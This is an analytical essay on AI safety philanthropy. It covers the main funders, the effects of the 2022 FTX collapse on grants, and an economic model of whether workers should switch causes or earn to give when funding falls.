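# Whether a fall in longtermist funding should move AI safety workers and projects to other causes or to earning to give

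## The question and who pays for AI safety work

AI safety work aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. It includes technical research, policy work and the training of newcomers, and a few very rich donors pay for much of it. When one of those donors drops out, people lose their income. For example, a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning might have a one-year grant of $120,000 to find new ways of working out what happens inside a language model. Eight months in, the fund behind the grant loses its own main donor and shuts. The closure is hypothetical, but the grant comes from *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, a list of invented but representative projects that the Long-Term Future Fund, a small-grants fund, published in August 2023.

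The researcher has roughly three options. The first is to stay in AI safety, with a new funder, a job at an existing organisation or a different project. The second is to move to a different cause area, such as global health or animal welfare. The third is earning to give, which means choosing a job for its pay and donating a large part of the salary. The first two are direct work, in which a person works on a problem rather than paying others to do so.

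Which option does the most good depends on marginal value, meaning the good that one more worker or dollar would add given what the field already has. A field is funding-constrained if it mainly lacks money and talent-constrained if it mainly lacks suitable people. Most fields lack some of both, so people usually argue about which shortage is worse.

AI safety funding is rising fast at the end of 2026. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. So the question applies to 2022 and 2023, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, and to any future fall in funding.

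Single funders do close even when funding is plentiful, though. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 for reasons other than a lack of money in the field. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its outgoing head explained that the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and that unusual grants created legal and reputational trouble for the fund's parent, the Centre for Effective Altruism. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good.) Where applicants had agreed, the managers passed nearly all the applications to a new funding platform. Those applicants lost one funder while others were expanding. A general fall in funding is harder on applicants because other funders become harder to get money from at the same time.

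### How the money reaches people

Money for AI safety work usually comes from a wealthy donor, who lets a grantmaking organisation decide who receives it. That organisation funds research groups and sometimes individuals, either directly or through a smaller fund that chooses the recipients. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest by the funding platform Manifund, gives rough figures for the main channels, some of which appear below.

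| Channel | Whose money | AI safety giving in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $409 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | wealthy donors it advises | $60 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | several donors | about $15 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million |
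| Long-Term Future Fund | small donors and larger funders | $1.2 million |

Manifund counts two whole Coefficient funds, so its total for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million, which covers a narrower set of work. Manifund's 2025 entries add up to about $566 million, and Coefficient accounts for 72% of that. Most of Coefficient's funding comes from one couple, whose money comes from Facebook and the software company Asana. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the organisation directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, the couple's foundation.

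The list of names also makes the field look less dependent on a few funders than it is. Moskovitz joined Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, as a second funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and is paying $29 million of the $63 million it recommended. Both men also back Lightcone Commons, the platform that took over applications for the Long-Term Future Fund, which had drawn about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy. In September 2026 Coefficient handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation to which it had already given $25.6 million. By November, on Manifund's count, BlueDot had made 95 career transition grants averaging about $59,000. Recipients deal only with BlueDot, but much of BlueDot's money comes from Coefficient.

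Donors use pooled funds because a fund that reads thousands of applications finds projects a lone donor would miss, and because it spreads the cost of vetting and payments over many grants. These funds matter most to people like the researcher described at the start. When it launched a successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, EA Funds said that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project runs. It added that many institutional funders do not make grants that small, and that applicants who cannot get money in time may take a PhD place or a safer job instead.

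AI companies employ some safety researchers, and a philanthropist's bankruptcy does not affect those salaries. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, estimated that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture together spent $32 million a year on their safety teams. It multiplied the guessed size of each team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover overheads. The estimate used an outdated headcount of 164 for Anthropic, so it is useful mainly as a guide to past spending.

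Governments also fund AI safety work. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation are jointly offering universities awards of about $1.5 million for work on making AI systems controllable and understandable.

Universities may provide little independent funding for AI safety. The *Overview* judged that most of the academic safety groups it listed drew on the same donors, and that even the National Science Foundation's $20 million safety programme for 2023 and 2024 included $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Its best guess for academic money from elsewhere was about $1 million in a normal year, with a range of $220,000 to $64 million depending on what one counts as safety research, so the guess is not very reliable.

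*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the field had about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 others, up from 400 in total in 2022. In a field this small, one large funder's decisions can affect a sizeable share of the workers.

### The funding bar

A funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's bar was unusually visible. A fund manager scored each application from −5 to +5, others could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, then rose to 2.5, and was 2.9 by August 2023.

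One of the Long-Term Future Fund's sample projects was a year of theoretical work by a computer science graduate, for $85,000. An earlier training grant to the same person had produced little, and the fund would have supported the new project at a bar of 2.0 but not at 2.5. It expected to pay for the other researcher's $120,000 project even with only $1 million to spend over six months, about a fifth or sixth of its past rate. The bar rose partly because of lost money and partly because applications had become better and more numerous, which would raise it even on a constant budget.

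In early 2023, Open Philanthropy described its rougher method for setting its bar in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. Staff ranked nearly all the grants it had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by funders linked to FTX. They then asked what yearly spending would use up the available capital over 20 to 50 years, sorted the ranked grants into tiers, and looked at how far down the list a sustainable budget would reach. Under this method, one donor's failure raises the bar at another because more grants compete for the same budget.

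When one funder fails, another funder's grantees can lose their funding too. Suppose two funders have $10 million each, and each pays for ten projects costing $1 million apiece. If one fails and the other judges projects the same way, the remaining funder now pays for the best ten of the twenty. If good and bad projects were spread evenly between the two, it picks up five of the failed funder's projects and drops five of its own. The field loses $10 million of work, but only from the ten weakest projects, and half of the people who lose their jobs were never paid by the failed funder.

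Lightcone Commons builds this replacement into its rules. When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For a $300,000 project, a funder giving away $10 million would pay $200,000 and one giving away $5 million would pay $100,000. If the smaller funder leaves, the larger can pay the full $300,000, but it then has $100,000 less for projects lower on its list.

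In practice, donors only partly replace one another. A foundation with capital in reserve can spend it faster for a while, but the Long-Term Future Fund evened out its spending over months rather than years, so a drop in donations soon left less money for applicants. Several funders can also lose money at once. Open Philanthropy raised its bar for grants just as other funders' money disappeared, citing the fall in the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, among its reasons. Funders also have different priorities. Tallinn's include speed limits and off-switches for AI, and a group working on those may have no obvious second backer. Coefficient finds most of its grantees through its own research, so a project that loses its funder cannot count on being considered there.

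Funders still have a bar for grants when money is plentiful. Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, even while it triples its spending.

### Longtermist funding and AI safety funding

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* bases this view on the premises that future people matter, that there could be a lot of them, and that people today can make those future lives better or worse. Longtermist funding means donations meant to protect the long-run future. It covers AI safety, biosecurity (preventing catastrophic pandemics, especially engineered ones), nuclear risk and building a community around these problems. AI safety funding means donations for technical, policy and field-building work on severe risks from AI, whatever the donor's philosophy.

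Longtermist funding and AI safety funding overlap heavily but are not the same. A grant for pandemic detection can be longtermist and have nothing to do with AI. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years can fund safety research out of concern for people alive today. Open Philanthropy renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks" for much the same reason, since the risks it covers could kill many people in the near future.

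There are signs in 2026 that AI safety funding is separating from longtermist funding too. The Long-Term Future Fund had a broadly longtermist remit, although it mostly funded AI work in its last years. EA Funds announced that its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will for now support biosecurity and nuclear projects only where they overlap with AI. The donation platform Giving What We Can had relied on two funds to distribute small donors' donations for reducing catastrophic risks. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reported that both were closing.

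Work on nuclear risk looks the worst off for funding. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants* (2026) describes an open call for work on nuclear dangers that drew nearly 500 applications and funded twelve. That success rate is weaker evidence of a shortage than it seems, because open calls attract many poor applications in any field. An AI safety round that Manifund hosted the same year funded 33 of 581 projects. The small total of $5.4 million is stronger evidence. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants, by contrast, rose from $65 million in 2025 to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

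Non-AI longtermist funding is uneven but not collapsing, and total longtermist funding has very probably risen along with its AI part. But longtermist funding and AI safety funding could move in opposite directions. If longtermist donors lost their fortunes while companies, governments and newly rich AI employees took up AI safety for their own reasons, a nuclear policy analyst would face a funding shortage and an AI safety researcher might hardly notice. Advising both to change fields because longtermist funding had fallen would be a mistake for at least one of them.

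### Three decisions

Discussions of a fall in funding often conflate where a donor gives, where a worker works, and whether an organisation continues a project. A fall can affect these decisions in opposite ways. When the funding bar rises, good projects go unfunded, so a donor who still has money can do more with each dollar in AI safety than before. That gives the donor a reason to fund AI safety, but a researcher whose project has just fallen below the bar may have a reason to leave, since nobody will pay their salary.

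Changing course is also harder for researchers than for donors. A donor can easily redirect next year's gifts, while a researcher who leaves gives up skills and contacts that took years to build, and may find it hard to return when funding recovers.

An organisation can often cut part of its work instead of all of it. In its 2023 ranking, Open Philanthropy sometimes scored the first million dollars of a grant well above the next million, because each extra dollar adds less to a project. A group with such a grant might lose its newest programme and keep its core work. The people on the cancelled programme would still have to decide what to do next, but the end of one project is weak evidence that they or donors should leave the field.

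## The funding drop of 2022 and 2023

Longtermist funding has fallen sharply once. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and the Future Fund, a charitable fund that FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried had launched that February, stopped paying its grants. Open Philanthropy's capital had already been shrinking for a year.

### The boom

In July 2021 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism. They were giving away about $420 million a year, or roughly 1% of that total. Both figures covered every cause the movement supports, including global health, so AI safety's share was far smaller. Todd warned that the numbers were extremely rough and mostly off the top of his head. The $420 million estimate dated from early 2020 and used Open Philanthropy's average giving from 2017 to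 2019.

Todd concluded that money had grown faster than the number of people who could use it well, and called the difference a funding overhang. He illustrated it with partly invented numbers. In his example, the movement has 7,500 people and its donors employ 30% of them at $100,000 each, which costs $225 million a year. The donors hold $50 billion and can spend 2% of it, or $1 billion, each year indefinitely, so $775 million a year is left over. The same calculation for 2015, with $10 billion and 2,500 people, leaves $125 million.

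About $39 billion of the $46 billion belonged either to Moskovitz and Tuna or to the founders of FTX. Todd pointed out that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a market crash, and that owners of such large stakes could not sell much without pushing the price down. The FTX founders were then giving away only millions of dollars a year. Much of the committed total therefore depended on an estimate of what a two-year-old company was worth.

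The estimate was higher still by May 2022, when William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders and a member of the Future Fund's team, published *EA and the current funding situation*. He put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion and said Bankman-Fried intended to give away essentially all of it. MacAskill noted that crypto fortunes are volatile and that total funding could fall a lot if FTX crashed, but he still expected it to grow. He thought the movement should prepare mainly for having more money, because it could do more good if that happened.

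By MacAskill's figures, spending only the investment returns would have meant giving away about $2 billion a year. He therefore recommended projects that could use large sums, even if they were less cost-effective, and less desk research before making small and medium-sized grants. This advice was reasonable if the money was coming, but an organisation that followed it would have been hiring on a budget that partly depended on one cryptocurrency exchange.

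### What the Future Fund promised

The Future Fund aimed to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in 2022. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) put the fund's expected share of that year's longtermist grants within effective altruism at up to 40%.

The amount the fund actually gave is harder to determine. The totals below come from that article and five others: Fortune (2022), Inside Philanthropy's *The Philanthropic Fallout from the Collapse of FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022), an Associated Press report by Gamboa (2022), a New York Times report reprinted in the Deccan Herald (2022), and DeepLearning.AI's *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* (2022).

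| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $90 million | the Future Fund, according to the FTX Foundation in October 2022 | Deccan Herald |
| $140 million | the whole FTX Foundation, on the same date | Deccan Herald |
| $160 million | Future Fund awards by 1 September 2022, including promises | Fortune, Inside Philanthropy |
| $190 million | the Future Fund alone | Inside Philanthropy |
| $190 million | the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits together | Gamboa |
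| over $530 million | grants, investments and promises to more than 70 AI-related organisations | *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* |

The two $190 million figures contradict each other, because the Future Fund was not the only FTX charity giving money. None of the totals separates money paid from money still owed. The $530 million figure is the most misleading for this subject, because $500 million of it was an investment in the AI company Anthropic, which leaves about $30 million for everyone else.

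The fund spent fairly little on AI directly. By the middle of 2022 it had made about $132 million in grants and investments, including $20 million for AI, $30 million for biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes, and $34 million for effective altruism. MacAskill had guessed that the fund would give $300 million that year. At the same proportions, about $45 million would have gone to AI. Some of the other money would have reached AI safety workers indirectly, since the fund's largest grants included $15 million to Longview and $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

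FTX failed within days. A news report about its ties to Bankman-Fried's trading firm led customers to withdraw their money, much of which FTX had already spent, invested or given away. On 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy, the Future Fund's five-person team, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned. They warned in their resignation letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to.

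Bankman-Fried had not set up an endowment to keep the payments going. The Deccan Herald reported that he had explained a month earlier that he was not liquid enough and was paying as he went. A grantee due several instalments could therefore lose all the remaining ones at once. The news organisation ProPublica had received a third of a $5 million grant from another of Bankman-Fried's charities when the rest went on hold.

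Grantees who had already received their money could lose it too, because the bankruptcy estate sought to recover it for FTX's creditors. Effective Ventures, then the parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, announced in December 2023 that it had paid the estate $26.8 million, all that it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. A court-appointed examiner reported in 2024 that the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court.

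The estate's lawyers started with the largest donations and decided the smallest were not worth pursuing. However, an Open Philanthropy employee who followed the case knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received letters asking for the money back. A researcher living on such a grant could not be sure of keeping it.

### Open Philanthropy's pause

Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants on the day the Future Fund's team resigned. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, expected to be choosing from many more projects if FTX stopped funding them. Open Philanthropy's capital had also fallen over the previous year, partly because Meta's shares had dropped, while its spending and the number of people doing longtermist work were growing. The fall in capital and this growth had nothing to do with FTX, so Open Philanthropy's bar for funding would probably have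 risen somewhat even if FTX had survived.

Inside Philanthropy reported that Moskovitz's net worth fell from $21 billion in November 2021 to $12 billion a year later. Karnofsky thought public estimates were too low because they left out money already in foundations, which Moskovitz put at about $3 billion. The two fortunes that Todd had valued at a combined $39 billion were now worth roughly $15 billion.

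That is a large loss, but by Todd's arithmetic it would not have caused a shortage. Spending 2% of $15 billion gives $300 million a year, still more than his $225 million wage bill. However, his calculation leaves out costs other than wages, and the same money also had to pay for global health and animal welfare. Whether a particular researcher can get a grant this year also depends on how quickly donors are willing to spend, so their total wealth is a poor guide to it.

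During the pause, Open Philanthropy kept paying the grants it had already committed to, and gave money to core grantees that a funding gap would have badly disrupted. It also continued to make some urgent grants, especially small ones. People could still apply, but it would not evaluate most applications until the pause ended. Karnofsky expected many applicants to wait about a month and to get funding within three months.

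Open Philanthropy's pause ended around the turn of the year, after less than two months. It announced the end of the pause and its new funding bar about a month later.

### How Open Philanthropy set the new bar

The new bar came from the ranking of past grants described in the previous section. The head of each grantmaking team ranked that team's grants by asking, for any two grants, which one Open Philanthropy would make if it could make only one. The team heads used rough estimates of impact and a good deal of intuition. Karnofsky then merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team heads.

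Next came the budget. If a fund has capital K, earns a real return of r a year and wants to run out after T years, it can spend this much each year:

K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

With a 5% return, that comes to about 8% of the starting capital each year for 20 years, or about 5.5% for 50 years. A fund with $5 billion could spend roughly $400 million a year for 20 years or $275 million a year for 50 years. Spending slightly less than 5% would never use up the capital. Karnofsky regarded the difference between 20 and 50 years as fairly small, so he did not have to settle exactly how long the money should last. He also assumed that longtermist work would get 30–50% of Open Philanthropy's total funding. It had received about 30% up to the end of 2022.

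After comparing the cost of several cut-offs, Karnofsky and his colleagues decided to fund everything in tiers 1 to 4, where tier 1 held the best grants. They would fund a tier 5 grant only under certain conditions, such as when it took little time to investigate and Open Philanthropy would be free to stop funding it later.

About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grant money from the 18 months before the ranking would have passed at tier 4 or better, and about 70% at tier 5 or better. Karnofsky's best guess was 55%, and he stressed that missing the bar did not make the other 45% bad grants.

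These percentages measure dollars, so a few large grants could change them a lot, and they do not show how many people lost their funding. Many of the grants would not have come up for renewal in 2023 anyway. The percentages also exclude the grants by FTX-linked funders that Open Philanthropy had ranked alongside its own, so they do not show how the Future Fund's former grantees fared under the new bar.

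Karnofsky still expected Open Philanthropy's total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise in the coming years. Spending can stay flat even when the bar for grants rises. Suppose a funder spends $100 million, all its grants come up for renewal at once, and 55% pass the higher bar. It renews $55 million of them and has $45 million for new applicants, including people who used to rely on FTX. Its spending has not changed, but projects that received $45 million have lost their grants. A steady budget at the largest funder therefore gave little protection to any particular grantee. Karnofsky expected to end more grants than usual, but said that Open Philanthropy generally tried to give organisations time to plan for it.

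Open Philanthropy also set the bar higher than its capital required. Roughly doubling its spending would have put it on course to run out of money within about 20 years. Karnofsky wanted room to increase spending because he expected good projects to grow faster than the available money over the next few years. This made it less likely that the bar would have to rise again soon, but it left some projects unfunded in 2023 so that others could be funded later.

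Ideally, Karnofsky would have estimated each grant's value per dollar and compared it with that of the worst grant Open Philanthropy would ever make. He had seen several attempts at this but did not trust the results enough to act on them, so the bar depended heavily on a spending plan. A researcher who fell just below the bar in 2023 learned that Open Philanthropy preferred other projects at that budget. This is weaker evidence against the work than a judgement that it was not worth doing.

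Applicants could not see where they stood either, because Open Philanthropy did not publish the tiers. Several readers asked for the list, and people from the research group Rethink Priorities and from Lightcone were happy to have their organisations' tiers made public. Others worried that readers would treat a quick ranking of grants as a ranking of organisations. One commenter with knowledge of Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, thought the uncertainty made its research team more hesitant to start longtermist charities. Karnofsky encouraged people who were unsure to apply, because he had seen strong applicants underestimate their chances.

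### The Long-Term Future Fund's shortage

Smaller projects were still short of money months after the pause ended. In late August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund appealed for donations. It had raised its funding bar twice since November 2022, first because longtermist funding had fallen overall and then because it was worried about its own cash.

Linchuan Zhang, the fund manager who wrote the appeal as Linch (2023), set out the gap for the next six months:

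- The fund could usefully spend $1 million a month, plus $200,000 towards running costs, for a total of $6.2 million.
- It expected about $700,000 from individual donors. Open Philanthropy had offered to add $2 for every $1 donated, which would bring this to $2.1 million.
- That left a gap of $4.1 million. An extra $2 million or so from donors would close it, because Open Philanthropy would add $2.1 million before reaching its limit of $3.5 million.

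The figure of $1 million a month already reflected the higher bar from November 2022, so the fund was short of money even for projects that met the stricter standard.

The FTX crash was only one cause of the drop. Linch thought donations were low largely because the crash had left other longtermist organisations needing money too, and partly because technology shares and cryptocurrencies had done badly. Open Philanthropy had also replaced its fixed grants to the fund with the matching offer for six months. Both organisations wanted the fund to be more independent, and Open Philanthropy wanted less risk to its reputation from the connection. Those aims were reasonable, but the change left the fund with less guaranteed income when other donors were giving less.

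Many of the people waiting were new researchers. Oliver Habryka, another fund manager, described a large group of applicants from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. They wanted money to continue the research they had begun there, and their applications were urgent and better than usual. Habryka thought the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, wanted to fund a third to a half of one batch of AI safety projects, but the fund was on track to support far fewer.

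Fund managers have an incentive to make their grants sound good when they ask for donations. Habryka's view is more believable because he also had reservations about the fund and was unsure it could use more than about $2 million well. He expected more and larger funders to step in by December, so he thought donations were worth much more in August than they would be then.

The worst of the shortage ended quickly. By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, which became $3.3 million with the match. Linch no longer considered it very short of money for the next six months, although it could still make good grants with more. Donors had used up the whole match by late December.

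People donated about $1.3 million to the Long-Term Future Fund from January to August 2023, and another $875,000 in September, after the appeal. The quick response suggests that some donors had money to give and had not realised how much the fund needed it. A few large gifts could account for much of the September total, so it does not prove that small donors can replace a large one. The sums were also tiny compared with what FTX had been expected to give.

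### What happened to the people affected

There is little evidence about what the Future Fund's grantees did next. No published survey seems to have tracked how many stayed in their field, moved to another cause or took a better-paid job. This evidence would help most in deciding what workers should do when funding falls.

In November 2022 Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees in its longtermist areas who had not received all their money, or had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's customers and creditors. Nonlinear, a smaller group, offered emergency funding of less than $10,000. Some readers wanted Open Philanthropy to spend much more on keeping projects going for a year, while others preferred short exit grants for the weaker ones.

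Open Philanthropy recommended a total of $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees with career transitions. If the average grant had been $50,000, that would have covered about 15 people. The total excludes grants to organisations, and Open Philanthropy did not report what the recipients moved on to. Some may have found other work in AI safety.

Broader data on effective altruism shows a decline after the collapse, but does not separate the effects of lost funding from those of the movement's damaged reputation. New pledges to donate through Giving What We Can fell by about 70% in 2023. In a December 2022 Rethink Priorities survey, 38% of respondents from the movement said the crisis had made them less likely to associate with effective altruism. People may have left AI safety that winter because they had no grant or because they no longer trusted the people around them.

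The AI safety workforce as a whole nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025. But the total can grow even when many people leave, and hiring new people in 2024 did little to help researchers who had run out of money in 2023.

The length of the shortage depended on the funder. Organisations with existing Open Philanthropy grants kept receiving their money, although some faced a harder renewal. New applicants to Open Philanthropy waited up to about two months and then faced a higher bar with no end date. People who relied on the Long-Term Future Fund had about ten months of rising standards and scarce cash before the September donations arrived. People with unpaid Future Fund grants had to find another funder or go without, and some who had been paid were still dealing with claims for the money a year or more later.

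## What a fall in money does to the value of a worker and of a donation

A small economic model shows when a fall in funding pushes donors and workers in opposite directions, and how strongly.

### Two inputs

Suppose the results of AI safety work depend on two inputs, workers (L) and the money left after paying their salaries (K). That money buys computing power, contractors, travel and office space. The essay *Concave and convex altruism* calls inputs like these "factors of impact", by analogy with a factory's labour and capital.

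The marginal value of labour, MPL, is the extra result from one more worker when the money stays the same. The marginal value of money, MPK, is the extra result from one more dollar when the workforce stays the same. If Y stands for total results, then:

MPL = ∂Y/∂L and MPK = ∂Y/∂K

A funder's bar is roughly its estimate of MPK, which normally rises when money gets scarcer and falls when it gets more plentiful. Money got more plentiful in 2026. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, lowered its bar that year from eight to six times its benchmark, and that Coefficient Giving lowered its own from 2,000 to 1,000 times a different benchmark.

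### How easily money can replace workers

The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily money can replace workers. In *Funding Constraints for EA Orgs*, the blogger jefftk (2017) asked whether professional organisers could run the effective altruism movement's main conference, with people who know the community doing only jobs such as choosing speakers. If they could, σ is high for conferences. It is probably lower for researchers with original ideas, because it is harder to think of what a funder could buy in their place.

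More exactly, σ is the percentage change in K/L that goes with a 1% change in MPL/MPK, for a fixed level of results. If σ is the same for every mix of money and workers, then:

MPL/MPK = A × (K/L)^(1/σ)

where A is a constant. Now let K fall while L stays the same. MPK/MPL rises by the fall in K raised to the power 1/σ. If K halves, a dollar becomes twice as valuable relative to a worker at σ = 1, about 1.4 times as valuable at σ = 2, and four times as valuable at σ = 0.5.

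The function with this property is the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function:

Y = [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here a is the weight on money. At σ = 1 the function becomes Y = K^a × L^(1−a). Economists call the inputs gross substitutes if σ is above 1 and gross complements if it is below 1. At σ = 0 the field needs money and workers in a fixed ratio, so more of one without the other adds nothing.

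There seems to be no published estimate of σ for donations and safety workers. The nearest evidence is in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which estimates σ for computing power and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. With 27 yearly observations, one version of its model gave 2.58. The other, which counted how many near-frontier experiments the computing power could support, gave a figure indistinguishable from zero. The paper also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. So even for AI companies, σ could be almost anywhere in the plausible range.

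AI may be raising σ. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, urges funders to support projects that can usefully spend more than $100 million on computing power or automated AI labour. If such projects succeed, money will buy research that used to require people. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a shortage of human labour can still hold up research if AI agents can do only some parts of it.

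Funders can also spend money on hiring, which raises L. Mark Xu argued that this works badly for longtermist research because suitable people are rare, many of them care little about a higher salary, and research is hard to supervise, so employers want staff who share their aims. Someone from Rethink Priorities replied that the organization had hired many longtermist researchers, some of whom would otherwise have worked on something else, and could hire more with more money. Another commenter objected that the organization was recruiting from a community that other people had built. Both could be right if money can quickly bring in people who are already interested but takes years to produce more of them. The model therefore holds L fixed, which suits the first months after a fall in funding better than the following years.

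### The break-even donation

Suppose a worker with salary c leaves AI safety for a well-paid job and donates D a year to the field. The field loses MPL. It gains c + D dollars, because it no longer pays the salary, and each dollar is worth MPK. The gain equals the loss when:

D = MPL/MPK − c

Someone who could donate more than D, the break-even donation, would do more good by earning to give than by staying. D varies greatly between people. For example, jefftk guessed that it might be around $50,000 a year for someone who would be all right at direct work and $500,000 for someone who would be really good at it.

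80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) defines a cause as short of a type of talent if one more paid worker of that type would add much more than extra funding equal to the worker's salary. In terms of the formula, this means that MPL is far above c × MPK or, equivalently, that the break-even donation is far above zero.

The formula should include a researcher's salary only if the field's donors pay it. When a safety researcher leaves an AI company, the company keeps the salary, so the break-even donation is MPL/MPK. A fall in donations therefore gives company researchers less reason to leave than it gives equally good researchers who live on grants.

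Christiano (2013), in draft notes on choosing between direct work and earning to give, suggested estimating what a worker is worth in donations by asking an employer whether it would rather hire the applicant or receive a given sum from them every year. The answers can vary widely. When 80,000 Hours asked four biomedical professors how much annual funding they would trade for an especially good researcher, the lowest figure was around £100,000 and two were in the millions.

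Christiano preferred to ask how the applicant compares with the next person the organisation would hire. An employer can judge that better than it can judge a career's value in dollars. It also has a reason to favour the job over the donation, because it is sure to benefit from the applicant's work but may never receive the money.

### What happens when the money halves

The following numbers are illustrative. Let K be $100 million, L be 500 and the salary c be $100,000. Salaries then cost $50 million, and the total budget is $150 million. Returns are constant, so doubling both inputs doubles the results. The inputs start with equal shares, so 1% more money adds as much as 1% more workers.

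One per cent of the money is $1 million and 1% of the workforce is five people, so each worker adds as much value as $200,000 of funding. Subtracting the worker's $100,000 salary leaves a break-even donation of $100,000.

Now a donor withdraws $50 million and everyone keeps their job. The whole loss comes out of K, which halves, while the total budget falls by a third. At σ = 1, results are proportional to the square root of K × L, so they fall by 29%. MPL also falls by 29%, because the same number of workers now produces less. MPK rises by 41%, because results have fallen by less than the money has. The table shows the same calculation for other values of σ, each from the same starting point.

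| σ | Value of one more dollar | Value of one more worker | MPL/MPK | Break-even donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | up 21% | down 15% | $141,000 | $41,000 |
| 1 | up 41% | down 29% | $100,000 | $0 |
| 0.5 | up 78% | down 56% | $50,000 | −$50,000 |

If σ is 2.58, as Whitfill and Wu estimate, the break-even donation would be about $53,000. If σ is close to zero, it would be close to −$100,000, because an extra worker would add nothing and still cost a salary. Uncertainty about σ therefore matters a lot for the average worker.

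A negative break-even donation means the average worker is no longer worth their salary. The field would get more done with one fewer worker and $100,000 more to spend on everything else, even if the worker who left never donated.

Even so, not all 500 should leave, because each departure frees some money and makes the remaining workers more valuable. At σ = 0.5, departures stop helping after about 86 people, which leaves 414 workers and about $59 million for other costs. The field then produces only about 3% more than it would with all 500. The model leaves out the harm from losing experienced people, which could easily be larger than that gain. A negative number for the average worker is therefore a good reason to stop hiring but a weaker reason for mass layoffs.

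A more productive worker on the same salary has a higher break-even donation. For someone twice as productive as average, it is 2 × $200,000 − $100,000, or $300,000, before the fall and $100,000 after it, at σ = 1. If this person could donate $150,000 a year, they should do direct work before the fall and earn to give after it. If they could donate only $50,000, they should do direct work in both cases.

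The fall also raises the standard a worker must meet to be worth a $100,000 salary. Before the fall, a worker half as productive as average just met it. After the fall, a worker must be about 70% as productive as the original average if σ = 2, equally productive if σ = 1, and twice as productive if σ = 0.5. The best option changes for people just above the old standard.

### Opposite implications for donors and workers

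At σ = 1, the fall makes an extra dollar 41% more valuable and an extra worker 29% less valuable. This gives donors who were undecided between AI safety and global health a stronger reason to choose AI safety, and undecided workers a stronger reason to choose global health. More generally, when money and workers make each other more valuable, a fall in money is a reason for donors to move into AI safety and for workers who are a weaker fit to leave it.

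This resolves a common disagreement over whether people should move into AI safety because it has become more neglected, or leave because the field can no longer support its workers. The first argument holds for donations and the second for some of the labour. Neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem receives relative to its size, is misleading here if it counts money and people together.

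These changes in value do not settle anyone's choice on their own. If a dollar did twice as much good in global health as in AI safety before the fall, a 41% rise in the value of AI safety donations would not make AI safety the better place to give. Likewise, a researcher who is far better at AI safety than at anything else may still do the most good by staying.

Both changes affect the case for earning to give, because someone who does it withdraws labour and supplies money. In the example, the value of a worker falls by 29% at σ = 1, but the break-even donation falls by 100%.

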